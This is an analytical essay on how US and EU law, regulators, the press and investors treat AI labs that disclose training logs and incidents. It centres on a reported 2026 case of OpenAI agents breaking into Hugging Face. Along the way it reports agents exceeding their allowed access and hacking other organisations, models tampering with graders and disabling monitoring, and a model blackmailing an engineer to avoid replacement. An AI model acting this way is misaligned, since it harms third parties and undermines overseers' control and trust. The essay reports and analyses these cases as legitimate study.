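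It is harder to tell whether an investigation after an incident is protected from disclosure. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's outside lawyers had directed the work. The court's reason was that Capital One had not shown that the report would have been substantially different if the bank had not expected a lawsuit. A lab that investigates mainly to fix its training would have trouble showing this too. It can have engineers write one report for repairs and lawyers write another for legal advice, but opponents in a lawsuit could usually still obtain the engineers' report.

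A lab that publishes part of a privileged investigation gives up protection for that part and may lose it for the rest. When a company discloses material in a federal case or to a federal agency, Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a) extends the waiver to undisclosed material only if the company waived intentionally, the disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject, and fairness requires considering them together.

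That rule does not directly cover a blog post, so courts rely on older decisions, which vary. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), the federal appeals court in New York considered a book in which a lawyer described conversations with his client. It held that publication had not waived privilege for the parts of those conversations the book left out, because the client hadn't used the disclosed parts against his opponent in court. Under that approach, a lab could publish a summary without losing privilege over the rest of its investigation. It would be much more likely to lose that privilege if it later told a jury that the investigation had cleared it while refusing to show the evidence behind that conclusion.

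Sharing privileged material with regulators can also expose it in lawsuits. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have held that a company can't give such material to a government agency and then withhold it from private plaintiffs. A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer to give both the public and officials a short account of the facts, with no legal analysis and little discussion of fault. Such an account can be accurate but leave out much of what other researchers would want to know.

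### Fixing the problem afterwards

A lab might also worry that fixing its training will look like an admission of fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 removes some of that worry. If a company takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. In the imagined lawsuit, the plaintiff could not cite the monitoring that OpenAI added after the break-in as proof that its earlier monitoring was negligent.

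But Rule 407 only covers steps taken after the injury. OpenAI repaired the internal server several days before its agents got into Hugging Face, so the rule would not keep evidence of that repair from the jury. A plaintiff can also use a repair made after the injury to contradict a witness, or to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it. The rule limits evidence at trial but not discovery, so the company may still have to hand over records of the repair.

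Many courts also exclude evidence of a repair but may admit a report from the investigation that led to it. Other labs can learn from the report's explanation of what went wrong. The rule gives a lab good reason to make repairs, but less reassurance about publishing a candid account of why it needed them.

### What the attorneys general asked for

State attorneys general can demand records before suing, so they don't have to survive a motion to dismiss first. OpenAI was already under investigation before the break-in. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed the company about subjects ranging from advertising to its models' tendency to flatter users, according to TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*.

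On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in. They asked it to preserve eleven categories of records and warned that failing to do so could lead to sanctions if litigation followed. After receiving the letter, OpenAI would have difficulty claiming that it didn't expect a lawsuit, even though the letter was not a court order.

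Alabama went further on August 20 with a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand to hand records over. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains sixteen requests, made under the state's consumer protection law. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* gives the deadline as September 14. The two documents overlap heavily:

| Subject | 15 attorneys general: preserve | Alabama: produce or describe |
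|---|---|---|
| July break-in | All related materials, including how OpenAI found out | The same, plus the staff and systems involved and records showing the damage |
| Unreleased model | All related materials | All related materials |
| Internal investigation | Reviews, investigations and public statements | No separate request, but covered by "all Documents relating to" the break-in |
| Other unauthorized access | Any earlier incident | Any other incident |
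| Notes left by models | The notes and OpenAI's response | The notes and OpenAI's response |
| Safety procedures | Policies and oversight for evaluations | The same, including concerns that they were lacking |
| Staff concerns | Concerns, complaints and recommendations about safeguards | The name of everyone who raised a concern about any model testing, and the related documents |

Both documents contain requests that draw on published information. Several items repeat phrases from OpenAI's July announcement, such as its description of models using "publicly exposed credentials". The item about notes repeats a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. OpenAI could not have kept that subject off the list by staying silent, because people who knew about the notes had talked to a journalist.

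Neither document specifically requests training logs, and both appeared before OpenAI published its detailed history of the training runs on August 26. But the requests about notes and unauthorized access aren't limited to evaluations, so they appear to cover the message board that agents built during training. Alabama also asked OpenAI to explain any missing record, including who destroyed it, when, how and why. If OpenAI claims privilege over a document, it must identify the author and recipients and give the basis for the claim.

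### The temptation to write less down

A written warning that a training task is teaching a model to cheat reflects well on the lab if someone acts on it, but otherwise it becomes evidence that the company knew about the problem by that date. Alabama's request for the names of staff who raised concerns has no date limit, so an employee who reads it might reasonably decide to raise the next concern in person rather than in writing. The 15 attorneys general demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers from retaliation, but an employee may still not want to become a witness.

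Companies have no general duty to create records just in case someone sues, and courts can sanction a company under Rule 37(e) only for losing records it should have kept. A lawyer concerned only with liability could therefore recommend storing fewer training logs and deleting them sooner, if no lawsuit or investigation was expected and no other law required the company to keep them.

For years Google let many employees' internal chats disappear after a day, even while it faced litigation. In the antitrust case brought by the games company Epic, the judge told the jury in 2023 that it could infer the lost chats would have hurt Google, and Google lost. In the US government's case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid creating a paper trail, but he imposed no sanction. A company that deletes records therefore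 runs a serious risk of punishment, though courts don't always impose it.

For AI labs, the argument is more convincing about written concerns than about logs. Engineers need logs to find out why a model has learned a bad habit, and without them a lab would struggle to prove in court that the habit was rare or that the lab responded quickly. The large searches that OpenAI and Anthropic ran in 2026 show that neither had a policy of keeping almost no records. Employees can, however, raise concerns in conversation without creating a document. Lawyers can still question the participants under oath, but they first have to learn that the conversation happened.

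## What liability can a disclosed log create or increase?

A plaintiff who obtains a training log still needs a legal claim that the log helps to prove. If a model cheats on a coding task in training and the lab throws the attempt away, nobody outside the company has lost anything, so nobody can claim compensation. The log matters if a model later harms someone, because it can show when the lab learned of the behavior.

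A plaintiff in federal court must show an injury. A Hawaii resident and AI safety advocate named Hunt asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from offering its products in the state until it adopted safety measures. He argued, among other things, that the products had a defective design and that OpenAI had failed to warn of their dangers. According to Midpage's summary of *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the harms he described were to Hawaii's economy, culture and safety in general. The court found that he lacked standing, the personal stake in a dispute that entitles someone to sue, though it let him rewrite four of his five claims. A log showing that OpenAI's models cheated wouldn't have given him standing, because it wouldn't show how OpenAI had injured him.

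### What a log helps to prove

The main US claims require different things, and a log of misbehavior helps with a different part of each.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove | What a log could help show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The lab had a duty to take care, failed to, and caused harm | The lab could foresee the harm |
| Product liability | A defective design or a missing warning caused harm | The defect existed before release, and the lab knew of the danger |
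| Punitive damages (an extra sum, on top of compensation, that punishes the defendant) | The defendant consciously disregarded other people's rights or safety | Staff knew of the danger and carried on |
| Computer intrusion | The lab knowingly entered a computer without permission, or caused someone or something else to | The lab knew its agents were getting out |
| Consumer deception | The lab made statements likely to mislead customers | The statements were untrue |
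| Securities fraud | The company knowingly or recklessly misled investors about something important, and they lost money by relying on it | The company knew the truth |

In negligence cases, judges sometimes test for carelessness with an inequality from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that isolating a training system properly costs $1 million and that a break-in would do $50 million of damage. If a reasonable lab would put the probability at 1%, the expected loss is $500,000, and skipping the precaution is defensible. But if the lab's logs show agents repeatedly trying to reach the internet, a reasonable estimate might be 4%, which raises the expected loss to $2 million and makes skipping the precaution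 careless. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but a log can change the verdict in the same way.

The logged behavior also has to resemble the harm. US courts usually accept earlier incidents as proof that a company had notice of a danger only if the incidents are reasonably similar. A record of a model tampering with the tests that grade its code is weak evidence that it would break into another company, while a record of an agent looking for a way past its network restrictions is much stronger evidence. Fear of negligence suits is therefore a better reason to be nervous about publishing attempts to get past network restrictions than about publishing most reward hacking, which is closer to test tampering.

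Some victims may not have a negligence claim. California courts usually don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a hacked company's main loss may be the cost of investigating and cleaning up. The company would probably have a stronger claim under computer-intrusion law.

A plaintiff in a product liability case can often win without proving carelessness, but it isn't settled whether an AI model is a product. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Product liability fits a research prototype that a lab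 never sells even less well. For a model that customers do use, disclosure can help the lab because the law requires a clear warning, though a line deep in a system card may not be clear enough.

An internal record can do the most harm by supporting a claim for punitive damages. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a collision. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and managers had gone ahead anyway. But California requires plaintiffs to prove conscious disregard by clear and convincing evidence, and a company is liable for punitive damages only if an officer, director or senior manager took part in the conduct or approved it. A log that only engineers read doesn't meet that test. OpenAI's statement that its incident-response leaders had not understood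 the agents' message board could therefore be quite a good defense to punitive damages, though it is a poor defense to negligence.

A disclosed log can support a deception claim when it conflicts with what the company has said elsewhere. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, he called its safety promises deceptive and cited its own published findings, including that internal agents could disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Publishing those findings gave the state evidence, but there would be no deception claim without the promises. A lab can reduce this risk by making fewer reassuring statements, without withholding any logs.

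### The first suit over the Hugging Face break-in

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the break-in, which happened during an evaluation. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

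LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer, or causing it to be accessed, without permission. LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from doing so, directly or through its agents, and doesn't ask for damages.

Almost everything specific in the complaint comes from material that OpenAI published or let outsiders publish. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) gives the fullest account of it.

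| Allegation | Published source |
|---|---|
| Agents had reached the internet by May 26 | OpenAI's technical report |
| OpenAI ran the tests without the filters meant to stop high-risk hacking | OpenAI's own account of the test |
| Agents went from a foothold to control of several groups of Hugging Face servers in under 13 hours | OpenAI's technical report |
| One agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking" | An OpenAI blog post |
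| Some agents' reasoning showed that they knew their conduct was out of scope and unethical | METR's report |
| Agents did not try to notify humans | METR's report |
| OpenAI's agents also attacked other targets, including Australian government websites | Disclosures after July |

Only OpenAI could have revealed that agents in training had reached the internet in May and that one of its teams had noticed. The suit accuses OpenAI of having known that its agents were "running amok", as Atkins (2026) put it, and this disclosure is some of the best evidence that it knew.

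The hearsay rule would also affect the two reports differently at trial. It doesn't stop a plaintiff from using a company's own statements against it. But METR's report is someone else's statement, so OpenAI could object to it as proof of what happened unless a witness from the investigation testified. A lawyer reviewing a draft might therefore worry more about the company's own technical report than about an outsider's harsher one.

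The word "knowingly" is a serious obstacle for LASST. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported that the complaint alleges the agents acted knowingly, and that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". OpenAI would naturally reply that the agents gained access by themselves and nobody at the company wanted them to.

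Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026, rules out the first half of that reply. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still use other defenses and present evidence about causation, foreseeability or someone else's share of the fault.

Even if OpenAI loses that defense, LASST still has to prove that OpenAI caused the access knowingly. US courts generally find willful blindness only when the defendant thought something was very likely true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company whose staff saw warnings and whose leaders misunderstood them sounds careless rather than willfully blind. Engineers' messages from May and June could change that assessment, but LASST would need discovery to get them.

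LASST first has to show that it is entitled to sue. It does not claim to have been hacked, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), and the anti-hacking law lets private parties sue only if they own or lease the affected computer or data. LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge a business's unlawful acts if those acts caused them to lose money or property. LASST claims it lost dozens of hours of staff time, diverted from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public. It had given three such briefings.

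This argument has some support in California law. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that staff time can count toward standing if an organization spends it responding to a threat to its existing mission rather than preparing to sue. OpenAI can answer that a group like LASST briefs people about AI accidents anyway. It can also question whether section 1714.46 applies, because that section covers AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". LASST would have a harder time in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in 2024 that an advocacy group can't create standing by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

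Hugging Face would not have this difficulty, but it indicated that it would not take legal action, and the chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy it. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said he decided that "somebody" had to sue. OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident, said it had taken a series of actions in response, and called the lawsuit "completely without merit". News outlets had reported no ruling by late November 2026. A dismissal for lack of standing would not decide whether OpenAI broke the hacking law.

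### When a lab withholds evidence in Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, defines software, including AI, as a product, a classification that is disputed in the United States. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

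Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Hugging Face could not have claimed under it, and it probably wouldn't cover a prototype that never leaves the lab.

Its rules on evidence matter more for training logs. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. Many European countries have nothing like US discovery, so this is a considerable change for them.

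Suppose an AI agent deletes a woman's family photos while tidying her laptop. She has a record of the deletion, and the lab's system card says the model sometimes exceeded its permissions in training. This evidence might make her claim plausible, and the court could then order the lab to produce its training records of similar behavior. If the lab doesn't comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The lab can try to rebut that presumption. She must still show that the defect caused her loss, but the court can presume this too if the damage is typical of the defect.

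The presumption of a defect applies whatever the reason for the failure to disclose, whereas the harshest US penalties for lost records require proof of intent. The claimant gets less help if the lab deleted the records before anyone sued, because a court can order a defendant to disclose only evidence at its disposal.

Handing over the log may also hurt the lab. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defense. A lab whose own training log recorded the defect would struggle to prove that. Even without the log, a court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

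So the directive makes it riskier for a lab to stay silent once someone has sued, but it gives the lab no reason to publish logs beforehand. The woman with the lost photos might never have got her court order if the system card had been vaguer.

### Selling shares to the public

A private company has considerable freedom over what it discloses about its training, but it loses some of that freedom when it offers shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that registers shares for sale in the United States, is dated October 26.

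Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the registered shares can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated an important fact or left out one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the error or omission. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't. The legal protection that public companies normally have for cautious statements about the future also doesn't cover initial public offerings.

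Once its shares are trading, a company can also be sued for securities fraud under Rule 10b-5, which does require knowledge or recklessness. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone isn't fraud under the rule's ban on misleading statements, but a statement that misleads by leaving something out can be. A company that chooses to describe its models' behavior therefore has to describe it accurately.

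In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns that models could resist being shut down, blackmail people to stay in operation, or gain access to other organizations' systems against a user's intentions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic adds that such behavior could have worse consequences as models become more autonomous, and that people could sue it over harm its models cause. CBS News reports that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

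The filing also cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Citing actual incidents matters legally because a warning that something "could" happen can mislead investors if it already has. In 2018, Google's parent company, Alphabet, found a software bug that had exposed the private data of Google+ users. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet did not disclose the bug and told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Investors sued, a federal appeals court allowed the suit to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle it.

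An AI lab could repeat that mistake with a training log, but only if the contents would matter to a reasonable investor. One model tampering with its tests wouldn't meet that standard, but a pattern of misbehavior that forced a lab to delay its main product might. The three days of training that Anthropic discarded in February probably fall well short of it, while the company's month-long freeze on changes to training environments comes closer to meeting it.

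A factual error in a registration statement could also support a lawsuit, even if everyone who approved the statement was honest. Anthropic made that kind of error in July, when it gave an overconfident account of what its models believed, but the account was in a blog post and was only an embarrassment. Lawyers have good reason to prefer a broad warning to a precise rate of misbehavior that a later search might show to be wrong.

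Securities law pushes a company to mention each important risk, but it doesn't require the transcripts that would let outsiders judge how serious the risk is. This may help explain why the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the long filing treats alignment problems mostly as ordinary ones and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Anthropic can still amend the filing before it takes effect.

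### Records as a defense

Some researchers think fear of liability should lead labs to record and disclose more. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that transparency about risk management lowers the liability of responsible developers, and that current secrecy leaves everyone worse off.

Kierans and colleagues begin their legal argument with a 1932 case in which a US court found a tug's owners at fault because it lacked a working radio receiver, although going without one was common practice. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Courts therefore consider what was reasonable, not merely what was usual, and Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry some legal weight. A lab can use records showing that it followed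 such a standard to prove that it took care, but without them it can't rely on the excuse that its rivals were no better.

Kierans and colleagues also draw on other dangerous industries. They argue that aviation rules, which require developers to document software throughout its life, have helped innovation by making liability less uncertain. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut on nuclear security, in which judges, attorneys and insurers confirmed that thorough governance records can significantly reduce an operator's liability and help it get insurance and financing.

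This evidence is relevant but indirect, because it consists of what nuclear professionals expect, not the results of lawsuits against AI labs. Airlines and nuclear operators also work under detailed rules that specify what a good record looks like, whereas an AI lab may find out only when a jury decides. And as Kierans and colleagues explain, US law caps what nuclear operators pay for an accident, which makes it easier for operators to be candid.

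The argument is strongest when the record includes what the lab did next. Anthropic's log of a model writing notes to "the reviewer" would look bad by itself, but it is evidence of care when read with the decision to discard the affected training. OpenAI's records from the weeks before the break-in help the company less, because they show that it restarted its evaluations within days of finding that agents had taken over a server.

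A lab can keep its records private and still use them in its defense if someone sues it for negligence. Publishing them adds legal protection mainly when the lab is accused of failing to warn customers or misleading investors, and an accurate summary is often enough for that. A lab that cared only about liability would therefore have good reason to keep thorough logs and act on what it found, but much less reason to let outsiders read them.

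## How do officials, the press and investors treat a lab that discloses?

Disclosure can hurt a lab long before any court decides a case. Officials can open investigations, journalists can turn a careful finding into an alarming headline, and customers or investors can take their money elsewhere. Shortly after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, predicted that as long as reporting stays almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. They gave no evidence for this, and little existed in July, but the next four months allow a rough test of the prediction.

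### Investigations and lawsuits after July 2026

| Date (2026) | Action | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|
| August 3 | Letter from 15 state attorneys general | OpenAI |
| August 24 (announced) | Alabama's subpoena | OpenAI |
| September | Inquiry by US Senator Josh Hawley | OpenAI |
| September | California's formal investigation, followed by a subpoena at the end of the month | OpenAI |
| September | Letter to Congress from attorneys general of both parties, asking for regulation | The industry |
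| September 28 | Florida's request for an injunction | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman |
| September 30 (confirmed) | Probe by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency | Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs |
| November 16 | California's lawsuit | OpenAI |

Australia, where OpenAI's agents had attacked government websites, also held a hearing. Members of Congress demanded important records from OpenAI "to little avail", Mission Local reported in September. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes the FTC probe as the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents.

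Six of the eight actions targeted OpenAI alone or OpenAI and Altman. That seems to support Arnold and Llerena, since OpenAI had published a great deal. But OpenAI's agents had also done the most damage, another company had noticed the break-in first, and several states were investigating OpenAI before any of this happened.

### Florida before and after the disclosures

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened an investigation of OpenAI in April (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*) and sued the company on June 1. Both steps came before OpenAI's July disclosure, so neither can have been a response to it. The suit asked the court, among other things, to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting children's data without parental consent (EPIC, 2026, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

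In September, Uthmeier went further and asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval while the case was pending. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that he justified the request by citing OpenAI's recent security disclosures and Altman's own calls for the industry to slow down. In the motion, Uthmeier wrote that the company had asked the government "to tie them to the mast" and that he was answering its cry for help.

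Altman had told the UN Security Council five days earlier that companies shouldn't train models unless they could make an extremely strong case for keeping them under human control. Uthmeier quoted him and invited OpenAI to agree to the injunction if Altman was serious, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). Uthmeier also argued that, under the state's consumer protection law, Florida has to show only that it is likely to win the case and doesn't have to prove irreparable harm. If he is right, a public admission by OpenAI's chief executive is especially useful to him.

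The disclosures probably explain why Florida asked for more, but they don't explain its hostility. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes a single week in October when the state asked a judge to restrict children's access to Meta's platforms and sued the messaging service Discord over child safety. Neither action was a response to published research on misbehaving models. Procedure may also have affected the timing of the motion, because a federal judge had only recently sent the OpenAI case back to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, September 10, 2026).

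### How California used what OpenAI told it

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, based his lawsuit against OpenAI partly on a number the company had given his office. In the introduction to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he wrote that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. He repeated the number to the press, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

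Any lab's lawyers would notice that a company under investigation told an official how often something had gone wrong, and the official used the answer in a public accusation. Readers of the complaint's introduction can't tell how serious the 80 incidents were, or how many happened in training rather than in evaluations. A brief loss of control inside a test environment and a two-and-a-half-day attack on another company could each count as one incident.

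But Bonta also accused OpenAI of disclosing too little. He alleged that it had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and had answered his subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had dealt constructively with his office. The allegations in Bonta's complaint don't prove that OpenAI obstructed the investigation, but they do show that he wanted more information, so a shorter blog post would probably not have satisfied him.

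The 15 attorneys general had objected to much the same thing in August. Iowa's Brenna Bird, who led them, said that OpenAI had "downplayed the severity of this breach" and been vague in public, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office). All 15 were Republicans, according to *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026), while Bonta is a Democrat, so officials from both parties thought OpenAI had said too little.

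### Harm, delay and candor

Anthropic is the best comparison, because it announced its three break-ins before any victim had noticed them. It still had less trouble than OpenAI, which suggests that volunteering information is not the main thing that attracts officials. The FTC included Anthropic in an industry-wide probe, and Bonta said in September that his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Two months later he sued only OpenAI.

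The difference in harm could account for this. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by the end of September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). Anthropic's July review had found three break-ins. OpenAI said the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major lab had identified. That claim has some support, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta had also got into other companies' systems during tests, according to AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. But hundreds of agents attacking one company for days is much worse than most of the other incidents.

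Officials were also angry about how long companies took to notice or report problems. According to AWP, Bonta stressed that Hugging Face had noticed the attack before OpenAI did. He also alleged that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The Philadelphia police had a similar complaint about Anthropic, which took more than two months to find the false murder tip. Neither company could have avoided this criticism by staying silent longer.

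Google's experience fits Arnold and Llerena's prediction better. Google confirmed its May incident only after a press report, and no state is known to have sued over the incident. But the public knows little about what Google's model did, and Google may have been treated more lightly simply because the harm was smaller. A proper test would require a lab that hid an incident as bad as OpenAI's and was later caught, and no such case is known. A lab that was never caught would face no scrutiny over the incident, so the prediction is bound to be true in that limited sense.

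The record is more reassuring for misbehavior that stays inside training. None of the actions in the table was a response to Anthropic's account of its model writing notes to "the reviewer", or to OpenAI's study of models reasoning about their graders. Officials had no victim to protect in either case. A lab that publishes a reward hacking rate in a system card seems unlikely to be subpoenaed for it.

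The risk comes later, if an unrelated harm leads to an investigation and officials read everything the company has published. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Many safety researchers would want every lab to publish general findings like this one. OpenAI's researchers may reasonably have expected the report to start a discussion about supervision, but within weeks Bonta was using it to support a claim that their employer had deceived the public.

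Disclosing details about training can also prompt calls to regulate it. Ro Khanna, a California congressman, told Mission Local that he wanted a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he called "the exact issue that caused" the OpenAI incident. He could blame reinforcement learning with some confidence because OpenAI had published the history of its training runs. A lab that fears such rules has a reason to disclose less detail than OpenAI did.

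### The blackmail headlines

A lab can get bad press for a finding that harmed nobody. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card of about 120 pages. In one test it described, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that a newer AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the replacement. It did so in 84% of attempts even when the emails stated that the new system shared its values and was more capable.

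Anthropic wrote in the same passage that it built the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% rate therefore applies to a scenario designed to produce blackmail and isn't an estimate of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

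The headlines did not mention that the situation was fictional. TechCrunch's was *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline*, and the BBC's was *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. Both articles explained this further down, and the BBC also reported that the model's options were limited. The reporting was mostly fair, but many people read only the headline and could easily have thought that Claude had blackmailed a real Anthropic engineer.

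A second finding upset users more. Anthropic had tested what the model did when it discovered serious wrongdoing, such as a drug company faking trial data. If the model had access to a command line and instructions to take initiative, it would sometimes lock users out of systems or email journalists and the authorities. Anthropic wrote that earlier models had done this too, though less readily, and advised users to be careful with instructions that encourage bold action.

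Sam Bowman, who worked on alignment at Anthropic, described the behavior on X in a post that left out most of these conditions. Software developers were furious. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called the behavior a massive betrayal of trust and told Anthropic to turn it off. Bowman deleted the post because people were quoting it out of context, and explained that the behavior wasn't a new feature and wasn't possible in normal use. It appeared only in tests with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions.

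The users' worry was sensible, even if their anger was misdirected. A business can't risk using software that might mistake an ordinary document for evidence of a crime and send it to a regulator. But Anthropic's disclosure didn't cause the behavior, and a customer who switched to a less open rival might have got the same behavior without the warning. Theo Browne, a developer, soon built a public test called SnitchBench and found that other companies' models also contacted the authorities.

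Anthropic made the same comparison for blackmail in June, when it tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of attempts, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. For a month the public had associated blackmail with Claude, because Anthropic had looked for it and published what it found. This supports Arnold and Llerena's prediction better than anything the officials did, because the models behaved similarly and the main difference was that Anthropic had disclosed first.

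### Whether Anthropic became more guarded

Anthropic's next system cards became longer after the bad press, which suggests that such coverage does not always silence labs. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, ran to more than 200 pages, and Anthropic continued to test for unprompted reporting of wrongdoing.

Anthropic also made this kind of testing easier for others in October 2025, when it released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model tests another in many invented situations. In a trial on 14 models from several companies, Anthropic found that some would report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as a company putting sugar in candy. Its decision to publish this result suggests that it was not trying to make people forget the reporting behavior.

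Anthropic kept publishing similar findings after the most embarrassing coverage of a system card so far. A longer card isn't necessarily more candid, though, and nobody outside the company can tell what it left out. Its staff may have become more careful in other ways. Bowman's short post did more damage than the long passage it summarized, so an employer could conclude that researchers should publish in full but stay off social media.

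### Money

The blackmail headlines, which appeared while Anthropic was growing quickly, do not seem to have put investors off. In September 2025 the company announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, up from $61.5 billion in March. It said its annual revenue, projected from recent sales, had grown from about $1 billion at the start of the year to more than $5 billion in August. Anthropic may have lost some customers over the headlines, but any loss was too small to see next to the demand for its coding tools.

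The effect of the 2026 disclosures is harder to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't publicly traded that summer, so there was no daily share price to compare before and after an announcement. Private valuations change mainly when a company raises money, and by then investors are also reacting to new models and months of sales. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites an August report that AI-related venture capital in California totaled $366 billion in 2026, about half of it tied to OpenAI and Anthropic. An August total must come mostly from deals made before the July disclosures, so it doesn't show whether the disclosures worried investors.

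Anthropic still filed for its planned share offering in late October, three months after it announced its break-ins. No one knows whether investors would have paid more without the break-ins. Alphabet and Meta are already publicly traded, but their advertising businesses are so large that a test incident would barely affect their share prices. If Anthropic's shares start trading, researchers will be able to see how the price moves on the day of a disclosure, which would be much better evidence than anything available now.

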